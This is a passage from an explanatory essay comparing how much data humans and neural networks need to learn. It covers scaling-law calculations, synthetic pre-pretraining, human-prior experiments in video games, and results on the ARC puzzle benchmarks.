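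Patel reaches a very different total of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, counting all the senses. This is still a hundred to several thousand times less than a leading model reads. The two estimates differ because there is no standard way to convert what the eye sends into tokens. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on how brains and networks differ, considers the raw rate meaningless because most of what we see is so predictable. Someone looking at a screen in a room receives millions of bits a second, but almost nothing changes. The essay estimates that a picture contains the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. At 300 tokens a picture and one picture a second, a child of 12 has received about 60 billion tokens, which is within Patel's range.

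People who are born blind provide a better test than either calculation. Nearly all sensory data is visual, so a blind child receives perhaps a hundredth of what a sighted child does. Yet blind people are as intelligent as anyone else. If people learned so efficiently because of the amount of data they receive, losing 99% of it should have a large effect. Deaf people are also as intelligent as anyone else, and Patel points out that those who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language.

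The senses may still play some role. Blind children touch things, move around and hear what happens when they drop something, and a small amount of such experience may be enough to learn what objects are. But children cannot do without language, since deaf adults who grew up with almost none have lasting difficulties.

Adding pictures has not helped small language models much so far. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry trained on both images and text outperformed the organisers' baseline models. Either the pictures contain little that helps with language or nobody has found a good way to combine them with text.

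### Would a larger network need less data?

Larger networks usually learn more from each example. A human brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, while outside estimates put the largest models at about 5 to 10 trillion weights. Knoche thinks size explains a good part of the human advantage. A lifetime provides limited data, so evolution favored a very large brain that could learn more from it. AI developers have had plenty of text but limited computing power, so they have trained smaller networks on more data.

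Patel replies that no increase in size could save enough data. The calculation uses a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss after pretraining, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from hundreds of training runs. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), these estimates hardly depend on how one counts the weights.

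The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of it, the loss is lowest when

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

At that point the extra loss from too few weights is β/α times the extra loss from too little data. Unlimited weights would remove the first of these completely. The loss from too little data could then grow by a factor of 1 + β/α, and the total would be the same as before. Since this loss depends on D^β, the amount of data could shrink by a factor of

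(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed most of the original data and found that the published constants did not fit it well. Some had been rounded too much, and the program that estimated them had stopped too early.

| Constants | α | β | Data saved by unlimited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before rounding | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5-fold |
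| Corrected | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1-fold |

Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, a network of unlimited size would need about 188 billion tokens to reach the same loss, still almost a thousand times as much as an adult has heard and read. A network the size of a brain would save less data. A model with the best balance of weights and data needs about a quarter as much data for the same loss if it is made 20 times larger. Patel puts the maximum saving at about tenfold and concludes that people must be on a different curve.

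The saving is larger for models that have few weights for the amount of data they read. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train small models on far more than the best ratio of about 20 tokens per weight, because small models are cheaper to run. The larger Olmo 3 model read about 170 tokens per weight in the main part of its pretraining. By the same formula, unlimited weights would have cut the data it needed by a factor of about 27.

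A more serious objection is that Patel's calculation takes the formula far outside the range where anyone has tested it. A brain has about 500,000 synapses for every token its owner has met. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the formula is least accurate when weights and data are far out of balance, because it treats their effects as independent. They raise the sum of the two terms to a further power, which lets weights and data interact:

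L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

The extra exponent does not change which combinations of N and D give the same loss, so the saving from unlimited weights has the same form as before. But the constants are different, so the saving is 7.7-fold for one of the two sets of training runs that Videau and colleagues used and 2.7-fold for the other. A better formula therefore does not help Knoche's argument. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the Chinchilla formula becomes less reliable the further it is extrapolated. Besiroglu and colleagues could not fit the five runs with the fewest tokens per weight, which had unusually high losses. Very large networks trained on very little data with ordinary methods may therefore do even worse than the formula suggests.

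All these formulas describe networks trained in roughly the usual way. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training enormous networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets with very high learning rates. Such a network would perform badly for most of its training and memorise little, but might eventually generalise as people do. The proposal is speculative and would be expensive to test because it requires models with trillions of weights. But if it worked, the constants in Patel's calculation would no longer apply.

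### Getting more from the same text

Developers have seldom tried to make networks learn as much as possible from each page, because adding more text was cheaper. Knoche expects much of the gap between people and networks to close once developers try. The simplest method is to repeat the text, and training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text.

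A model can also generate extra training text. In 2025 Yang and colleagues searched a corpus for pairs of documents on similar subjects and trained a model to write one document when given the other. This required the model to identify the given document's subject and write about it from another angle. The researchers added the model's output to the training text of models with 3 and 6 billion weights. On question-answering tests, this gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given.

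In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Konwoo Kim and colleagues (2025) asked how well a network could do with 200 million tokens, the same amount as Patel's adult, if computing power were unlimited. When they enlarged the network and repeated the text, it eventually memorised the text and got worse on other text. They prevented this by penalising large weights about 30 times as strongly as usual, and then averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks. They estimated that the best combination of these methods needed about a fifth as much data as the standard method.

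Savings of this kind might add up, but these experiments don't show by how much. Most of them also require extra computing power. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* reports a strong correlation between the amount of computing a team used and its model's score. In the following round, Charpentier and colleagues limited how often models could go through their text, and the winners included new architectures and training objectives. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) tests its approach on BabyLM because the contest limits the number of words but not the amount of computing.

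### Practising in the imagination

AlphaStar first learned StarCraft II from human games that add up to about 18 years of play. Knoche calculates that it then played another 13,300 years' worth of games against versions of itself. Other programs need much less experience because they learn a model that predicts the result of each action in the game, and use it to practise or plan without playing.

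EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learns to play old Atari video games using a model that predicts the consequences of its actions. Before each move, it samples some possible actions and makes more predictions about the ones that look promising. It also uses its improved model to go back over earlier games and learn from them again. The researchers allowed it 100,000 moves in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play per game. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human tester gets 1. The program's median score was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43.

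The mean is so high because the program did extremely well in a few games. It beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human tester |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | about 70,000 |

The program is good at fast games that reward the player every few seconds. In Private Eye, the player searches a city for clues and may go a long time without scoring, so a program that knows nothing about the world has little to learn from. People start with expectations about doors, enemies and ladders, and they become much slower when researchers remove the visual cues these expectations depend on. On nine of the games, the human tester beat every learning program in the comparison.

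Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing it. It learned to predict the game from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised only in its own simulation of the game. Earlier programs that learned from recordings had used 100 times as much data and done worse. When the researchers supplied the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, the model still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions. Even so, 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work for a person.

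Whether these programs are sample-efficient depends on whether imagined games count as data. Steven Byrnes, who commented on Knoche's essay, thinks they should count when we compare programs with people. A person replaying a chess game in her head takes in little else, so people have much less time for imagined practice than computers do. But if real experience is scarce and computing power is cheap, only the real games matter. Knoche thinks leading language models have no equivalent of imagined practice. They learn some kind of world model from text, but developers do not have them generate practice from it the way Dreamer 4 does.

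### Learning to drive

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which is about 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. According to Knoche, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on their own, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised system.

Knoche objects that the teenager has also had a childhood, but counting those years removes only part of the difference. Patel includes all 16 years and still estimates that the companies' data is at least three to four orders of magnitude greater. This holds for Tesla but not for Waymo. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles would take 333 million hours, about 3,600 times as long, while Waymo's 200 million miles would take only about 70 times as long. Waymo has also trained its system on billions of simulated miles, and including them would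 raise its ratio to several hundred or more.

A fleet's total mileage is also a poor measure of how many miles it needed to learn to drive. Waymo's cars drive to carry passengers, and they don't learn from every mile. A commercial system must also drive better than a teenager who has just passed a driving test, because such a teenager is still a fairly dangerous driver and no company could sell a system that drove like one.

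Knoche thinks the main problem here is the size of the network. Both companies already train their systems in learned simulators, but the network that steers has to fit on the car's computer. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at 4 bits each. The teenager's brain has several thousand times as many synapses. A small network needs more data to make up for its size, and past a certain point more data will not help.

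Byrnes doubts that childhood experience explains the difference. If it did, he argues, a developer could let a general learning program watch videos, read books and explore virtual worlds for the equivalent of 18 years, and then give it 30 hours of driving lessons. This would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done, so Byrnes thinks somebody would have done it if any known method could learn that way. Knoche concedes that some ideas are still missing but disagrees that it would be so easy. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is still far more than 20 hours. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer.

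Patel gives a similar example from robotics. A person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to carry out complex, open-ended tasks on their own. The person already knows how objects behave and what the task is for, so this also compares a prepared learner with a much less prepared one.

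### The cost of the next skill

Language models allow a fairer comparison with people because pretraining gives them a long preparation too. Patel argues that they still need far too much data for each further skill. To show how specialised this data is, Patel cites its suppliers' job advertisements for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic paperwork for company takeovers, and consultants to write sample market research. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. The industry earns billions of dollars a year. An office worker, by contrast, can learn to tidy up a Word file in an afternoon.

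Knoche replies that pretrained models also learn many things quickly. A leading model often picks up a new notation from one example, uses an unfamiliar programming library correctly after reading its documentation once, and follows the conventions of a codebase within a session. Knoche compares this in-context learning to a child learning the word "zebra", since in both cases most of the learning happened long before.

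Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different levels of skill. A few examples in a prompt are often enough for a model's first attempt, while the experts' data are meant to make the model reliable at paid work. A newly qualified lawyer who drafts takeover documents has also had years of training. A fair comparison would need learning curves for an educated adult and a pretrained model on the same skill, from the first attempt to professional standard. The job advertisements show only how much data developers buy, which may be far more than the model needs to become competent.

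Researchers did measure part of such a curve in 2021. Danny Hernandez, Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained some networks on computer code from random weights, and others on the same code after pretraining on ordinary text. They then calculated how much extra code the untrained networks would have needed to do as well as the pretrained ones. This amount, the effective data transferred, followed a simple rule when code was scarce:

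effective data transferred = k · D^0.18 · N^0.38

D is the amount of code, N the number of weights and k a constant. A network with ten times as many weights gained 2.4 times as much from pretraining. One with ten times as much code gained only 1.5 times as much, so pretraining helped most, relative to the amount of code, when code was scarce. These networks were small by today's standards, and the rule compares networks only with each other. But it suggests that larger pretrained models need less data to learn a further skill, and that the data needed to learn a first skill is a poor guide to how much a further one needs.

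Developers have little commercial reason to cut the cost of training a model in a new skill much further. As Patel points out, a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training. A model can read them once and then use the skill in billions of sessions. In June 2026, Patel thought many jobs, including software engineering, would still involve daily problems too unlike the training data for this to work, but later that year came to expect much faster progress in AI. Knoche thinks human sample efficiency will protect a job only if its demands change faster than developers can train models to meet them and automating it would also cost more than the wages saved.

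## Experiments that remove or add prior knowledge

Researchers have tried both keeping people from using their prior knowledge and supplying such knowledge to machines. If people learn new skills from little data mainly because of what they already know, the first change should slow people down and the second should speed machines up.

### Taking familiar cues away from people

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a browser platform game in which the player has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and an angry pink creature, pick up a key and reach a door. The players knew only that they should finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys. The researchers then made other versions with the same layout and the same shortest route, most of which differed only in how things looked. Each version had 120 new players.

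| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need alternating left and right key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
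| Textured background, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All visual cues about objects hidden at once | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Turning the whole screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the average to about three minutes. Reversing the arrow keys had about the same effect.

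Recognising the objects helped people guess the goal. In the original game nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but when plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of 120 did. More basic assumptions had an even larger effect. With decoys in the game, people could no longer tell which places were worth exploring. When every platform looked different, learning about one did not help them recognise the next.

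Dubey and colleagues point out that the assumptions whose removal hurt people's performance most are also the ones that appear earliest in childhood. Infants treat objects as connected wholes by about two months and group similar things by three to five months, but they cannot recognise individual objects quickly until about 18 to 24 months. This fits the idea of core knowledge, although a cue may seem important just because the researchers disguised it especially well.

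With all the visual cues gone, players wandered almost at random. Many gave up, even though the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, so the average of 20 minutes probably understates how hard this version was. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

A disguised game might be harder for any player because the picture is more complicated. To check this, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a program on a smaller game, since the full one was too hard. The program knew nothing about keys or ladders and received a bonus for reaching situations that it had predicted badly. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces were platforms made no significant difference. The program did worse only when similar things no longer looked similar, and it then needed nearly twice as many moves. The researchers think this is because it used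 a convolutional network, whose architecture already relies on visual similarity. The move counts are averages over successful training runs only.

Even in the hardest version, the players still knew that things fall down, that the left key moves the character left, that games have goals, and that moving up or to the right usually means progress. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could barely finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

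The study also allows a rough estimate of how much of the human advantage comes from visual cues. In another simple game, people needed about 3,000 moves and the program needed about 4 million, or about 1,300 times as many. Hiding all the visual cues in the main game slowed people down only elevenfold. The games were different, so the two ratios can't be compared exactly, but they suggest that visual knowledge accounts for only part of the advantage. The rest could come from knowledge the players still had, from a better way of learning, or from both.

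Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In a game with a robot and a princess, 30 people assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program with human-like assumptions

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) instead gave a program, EMPA, some of the assumptions people bring to a new game. EMPA assumes that a game contains classes of objects, whose members may stay still, fly in a straight line, wander, or chase or avoid other objects. Objects affect each other only when they touch, and contact between the same two classes always has the same effect, such as pushing or destroying. It also assumes that the game ends when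 the number of objects in some class reaches zero.

This still leaves EMPA a lot to learn. With ten classes, more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games are possible. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 125, so in principle 125 well-chosen yes-or-no observations could identify the right game. EMPA looks for useful observations by bringing together objects from classes it has not yet seen touch. It works out which rules best explain what has happened so far, then plans by simulating the game under those rules.

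The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, in which every object was a plain coloured block. They measured learning efficiency as

efficiency = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / moves taken)

A player who wins all five levels in 500 moves scores 0.01. On 79 of the 90 games, EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human average, sometimes above it and sometimes below. A standard deep reinforcement learning program, DDQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player must fetch a key while avoiding fast-moving creatures. People and EMPA could win all five levels within 500 moves, but DDQN took 100,000 moves to win four and never won the fifth. DDQN also touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, while people and EMPA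 touched them only a few times.

However, EMPA had two large advantages. It received a list of the objects, their positions and their contacts, so it did not have to learn to see. It also described rules in the same language the researchers used to write the games, so the right rules were almost always among its hypotheses. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well when its language matches the task less closely. They also do not regard DDQN as a serious model of human learning, since its designers never meant it to learn as fast as possible.

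EMPA needed purposeful exploration as well as knowledge about objects. When the researchers replaced that exploration with mostly random moves, EMPA failed about as many games as DDQN. A player who moves at random is very unlikely to push several boxes into holes, fetch a key and then find out what the door does.

In an online discussion of Knoche's essay that included Byrnes, one participant cited EMPA as evidence that people's sample efficiency comes largely from their priors. Another replied that EMPA is not a deep network, so it is not evidence about the gap between people and deep learning. A third answered that known methods can match people when given good priors, and that people are unimpressive without theirs. EMPA supports the first claim, at least for simple games. The second is too strong, because even the people who had lost all their visual cues seem to have needed far fewer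 moves than the learning program did.

EMPA also shows that a system can learn fast without being general. It needs no training data for a new game, but it could not summarise a letter. On Chollet's measure, its built-in assumptions would count as priors, and a game written in its own rule language would require relatively little generalisation.

### Putting a prior into the starting weights

EMPA's assumptions are written in readable code, while a neural network has only weights. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) found a way to transfer assumptions from code to weights. They began with a prior over artificial languages. Each language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, and the prior favours rules with short definitions.

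They then drew thousands of languages from this prior. For each language, they trained a copy of the network on some of the strings and tested it on others. They used the copy's errors to adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better. This resembles the simulated evolution of Midler and Vazquez, except that each change is based on a gradient instead of random variation and selection.

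On 56 languages new to it, the prepared network learned from almost as few examples as a Bayesian program with the prior built in. A network of the same design without this preparation needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian program. The prepared network took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian program took between one minute and seven days.

The benefit was much smaller for English. McCoy and Griffiths trained their networks on 8.5 million words that parents had said to children, then measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between. Preparation reduced perplexity from 19.75 to 19.67. It helped more when data were scarce, reducing perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2 for a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text. The prepared networks also handled repeated structures better,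 such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen".

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, object that this method gives the network good starting weights but not a prior, because nothing in later training keeps the network close to simple rules. When they trained the prepared network for longer than McCoy and Griffiths had, it began to overfit. They also tested it on strings of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 As, the network correctly predicted where strings should end for up to 38 As, but stopped too early on longer ones. The Bayesian program learned the exact rule, which works for any number of As.

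This is a fair objection to calling the method Bayesian, but starting weights that make a network learn faster are still an inductive bias in the broad sense. The tenfold saving also remains, at least for short strings. Well and colleagues show that the network learned a useful approximation to the rule rather than the rule itself.

### Patterns before text

Researchers can also prepare a network by training it on artificial data before it sees any text, which they call pre-pretraining. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used patterns of digits that change over time. Their method has seven steps:

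1. Fill a 12 by 12 grid with random digits from 0 to 9.
2. Give a tiny neural network random weights, and leave it untrained. It reads a cell and its eight neighbours and produces the cell's next digit.
3. Apply this network to every cell at once, and repeat to get a sequence of grids.
4. Compress the sequence with gzip, a common compression program. Discard it if it shrinks to half its size or less, because the pattern is too simple.
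5. Cut each grid into 36 squares of four cells. There are 10,000 possible squares, and each is a token.
6. Train a transformer to predict the next token, using a different random rule for every sequence.
7. Replace the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back, keep the other weights, and start ordinary pretraining on text.

The rule is new each time, so memorising it doesn't help. The transformer has to infer the rule from the earlier grids and apply it to the next one, which is very similar to learning a task from a prompt.

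A model with 3 billion weights trained this way reached an ordinary model's final perplexity on web text 1.6 times faster, and its own final perplexity was about 6% lower. In tests on another text collection, 164 million tokens of digit patterns were better preparation than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The effect on reasoning varied. With the preparation, the share of a set of school mathematics problems that a smaller model solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%, while its score within four attempts on a mixed set of reasoning tasks rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

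Training on brackets first can also help a network learn language. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained networks on strings such as "([{])}", in which every bracket eventually closes but the pairs may cross. A model with a billion weights then needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same loss on text. The brackets also made models better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, which an equal amount of extra text did not. Random strings made later learning worse, so the structure of the data matters. Too much training on brackets was also harmful.

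People designed all of these patterns, but *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) uses a search to find better ones. A language model writes a program that generates artificial data, and a small network trains on that data and then on the real task. If the network does better than before, the search keeps the program and the language model then rewrites it. Networks trained first on data from the resulting programs learn text and code in 9% to 33% fewer training steps than networks trained first on data from a program written by hand.

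The networks in these experiments had only 690,000 weights. On Blocksworld, which requires a plan for rearranging stacks of blocks, networks that trained only on the task solved nothing, while networks that first trained on data from the search solved 21.6% of the problems on average, although three of the nine made no real progress. The language model that wrote the programs had read about planning problems and might have built knowledge of the task into them, so Gu and colleagues repeated the search without showing it any Blocksworld data. It wrote no rules about planning, yet the networks did about as well, at 19.6%. General practice with nesting, sequences and keeping track of changes seems to have been enough for this improvement.

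In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a network with 300 million weights on 150 billion tokens from invented languages instead of text. Each language came from a small random program that updates hidden numbers and outputs one byte at each step, and no language appeared twice. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean.

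At first the network could only guess, so it needed eight bits to encode each byte. After a million bytes, it needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. A million bytes of English is around 170,000 words, or about eight days of speech for a child who hears 20,000 words a day. The network also learned from its input to count and to identify the larger of two numbers. After 8,192 examples, it was right 97% of the time when one number was twice the other, but only 68% of the time when the ratio was 14 to 15. People's sense of quantity also becomes less reliable as two quantities get closer.

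This is direct evidence against the claim that a network can do well only on the kinds of data it trained on, provided that real and invented languages count as different kinds. Predicting bytes is also much less than understanding a language, and the network cannot connect the words to what they refer to. The experiment also did not exclude real text completely, because the researchers chose the settings of their random programs according to how well the network later predicted real text.

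### Why the benefit shrinks with more text

In October 2026, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues tested how robust these gains are in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*. They repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and found a similar improvement, with 5.4% lower perplexity. Then they changed the scale of the random starting values in the layer that turns tokens into numbers. This change alone reduced the ordinary model's perplexity by 9.0%, and the advantage from the digit patterns disappeared. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from compensating for poorly chosen starting weights.

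With each method tuned separately, brackets and digit patterns still helped models trained on 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but not those trained on 1 billion. McCoy and Griffiths saw a similar pattern with English. This is what one would expect of a prior, because a learner's assumptions matter more when it has less data. A child hears roughly 50 to 100 million words while learning to talk, so good starting assumptions could help a child a lot but hardly help a model that reads trillions of tokens.

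Training on artificial data also uses computing power that could be used for something else. When Stern and colleagues gave every method the same total computing power, training on ordinary text always did at least as well on their main measure, which was how well the model predicted new text. Even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, training on them again worked better than training on brackets or grids. Artificial data did raise a few scores on other tests, mostly in the runs with the least computing power.

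The models also got worse at predicting the artificial data as soon as training on text began. Mixing a little of the artificial data into every step prevented this, but did not significantly improve their predictions of text. The researchers suggest that this forgetting may explain why the early training helps so little later. The largest model had 881 million weights. Much larger models could behave differently, although the researchers found no sign that the methods improve with scale.

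The savings on real text in these studies are all less than twofold, while Hu and colleagues estimate that language models need 100,000 to a million times as much data as people. Either nobody has found the right artificial data, or most of the human advantage comes from something else.

### Grid puzzles without broad pretraining

In ARC, Chollet's puzzle benchmark, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids and must work out what changes within each pair, then make the same change to a new grid. ARC is useful here because a solver can attempt it without having read any text.

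The strictest attempt is CompressARC, a network with 76,000 weights. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) start it from random weights for each puzzle and train it on that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original version. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a yearly contest, each puzzle takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card.

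CompressARC looks for the shortest description of a puzzle by training a network to reproduce the visible grids. The loss rises with both the network's errors and the amount of information it uses. The answer is whatever the trained network produces for the missing grid. If every example turns red squares blue, one rule that covers them all is shorter than a record of each square, and the rule also gives the answer. Similarly, Ulyanov and colleagues restored images by training a network from scratch on a single damaged picture.

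As in that case, much of the performance comes from the architecture. Liao designed CompressARC so that swapping two colours in a puzzle or rotating it changes the answer in the same way. Other parts of the network can shift patterns across the grid or carry information along a row. The design therefore builds in a good deal of knowledge about grids before training, although the network has not been trained on any other puzzle. Even so, Liao and Gu did not expect such limited data to be enough to solve any puzzles.

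The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has about 7 million weights and won ARC Prize's first paper award in 2025. It starts with a draft answer and internal notes. According to ARC Prize, the network uses the puzzle, the draft and the existing notes to update its notes several times, then revises the draft. It can repeat this process up to 16 times. The published model solved 44.6% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7.8% of those in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version.

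The Tiny Recursive Model has read no text and trains only on puzzles. These come from the public ARC puzzles and ConceptARC, a related collection, and include copies that have been recoloured, rotated or flipped. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), the training takes about 750,000 steps with 768 examples each, or about 576 million presentations in all. The altered copies teach the network that particular colours and directions seldom matter, which Liao built into CompressARC. The model also trains on the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles, but not on those puzzles' answers.

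Other networks that train only on such puzzles have similar needs. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) trains a network with a simplified design on the same puzzles and alterations, and the network was still improving when training ended. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a network with 150 million weights that trained on several public collections of ARC-style puzzles and some private ones. The network computes for less than a second per puzzle. Trelis' *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training* added another collection, Re-ARC, and doubled the training, so we can't tell which change raised the score.

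| Solver | What it had besides the puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | built-in symmetries and grid operations | 20% | |
| *BDH-CQ* | several collections of ARC-style puzzles | 29.5% | |
| Small transformer | training from scratch, including at test time | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | public puzzles, ConceptARC and altered copies | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* | the same | 50.0% | 8.3% |
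| Tiny Recursive Model, from Trelis | the same kinds of data plus Re-ARC, with twice the training | | about 15% |

Higher scores on ARC-AGI-2 are possible without broad pretraining. A model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, has reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The symbolic program AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 puzzles in the public evaluation set (13.33%). A symbolic program works with concepts its developer built in, so like EMPA, it replaces training data with human knowledge.

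These results count against the idea that solving abstract puzzles requires a model trained on much of the internet. They are less of a problem for the per-task argument, because most of these networks trained heavily on ARC-style puzzles and can do nothing else, which fits that argument's claim about networks. The exception is CompressARC, which trains only on the puzzle it is solving, but it fails on four out of five puzzles.

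### Do the puzzles reward visual knowledge?

Chollet designed ARC around core knowledge, so it compares people and machines fairly only if the machines have that knowledge too. A person looking at a grid immediately sees shapes, holes, symmetry and which things touch. A language model usually receives the grid as rows of digits, in which two vertically adjacent squares may be dozens of tokens apart. One participant in the discussion with Byrnes therefore argued that even benchmarks meant to measure sample efficiency on abstract problems favour people, because people already have visual knowledge.

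The commenter cited *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, a 2025 paper that treated each puzzle as turning one picture into another. It placed the grids on a larger canvas and used a standard image network. The network was trained only on ARC data, with further training on the examples in each test puzzle. A combination of such networks solved 60.4% of ARC-AGI-1, well above the Tiny Recursive Model's score, which suggests that finding a suitable visual representation of the grids is a large part of the problem.

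But finding a puzzle's rule takes more than visual knowledge. If visual knowledge were enough, image networks should solve nearly every puzzle, and ARC-AGI-2 would not be so much harder than ARC-AGI-1 for networks that use the same kind of grid. ARC-AGI-2 also comes with 1,000 public training puzzles that, according to *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), should teach solvers core knowledge. A network that practises on them learns some of what people learned or inherited long before they saw a puzzle.

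An experiment like the one with the platform game could separate the two abilities. Researchers could give people the grids as rows of digits, without colours or visible shapes, and count how many puzzles they still solve. At least two people have solved each puzzle in the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2 within two attempts, but they could see the colours and shapes.

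## How pretrained models do on tasks missing from their training

The networks that learned ARC puzzles from scratch could do nothing else, so they are weak evidence about large pretrained models, which the per-task argument is usually about. To test whether those models do well only on the kinds of task their training covered, researchers need tasks that were missing from it. Such tasks are hard to find because a leading model has been trained on much of what people have put online, and its developers can train it on imitations of almost any test once they know the format.

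Chollet has been building tests for this purpose since 2019, more recently through the ARC Prize Foundation, which he started with Mike Knoop. In the technical report on its latest test, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the Foundation also defends a strong version of the premise. It argues that models which reason at length can automate a domain if the pretrained model knows enough about it and if answers can be checked exactly during training. The Foundation considers human reasoning independent of domain knowledge, and concludes that language models "remain bound to task-specific training". This contrast is overstated, since people's expert skills seldom carry over to other fields either, but the claim about models can be tested.

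### From grids to games

AI systems made little progress on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, for about five years. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Training language models on more text hardly helped. Scores rose sharply only when models learned to reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the first version. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second in July 2026.

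The Foundation doubts that such scores still measure how well a model handles something new. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC or any colours. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code ARC uses. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data. A developer can also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, few private puzzles will differ much from one the model has practised.

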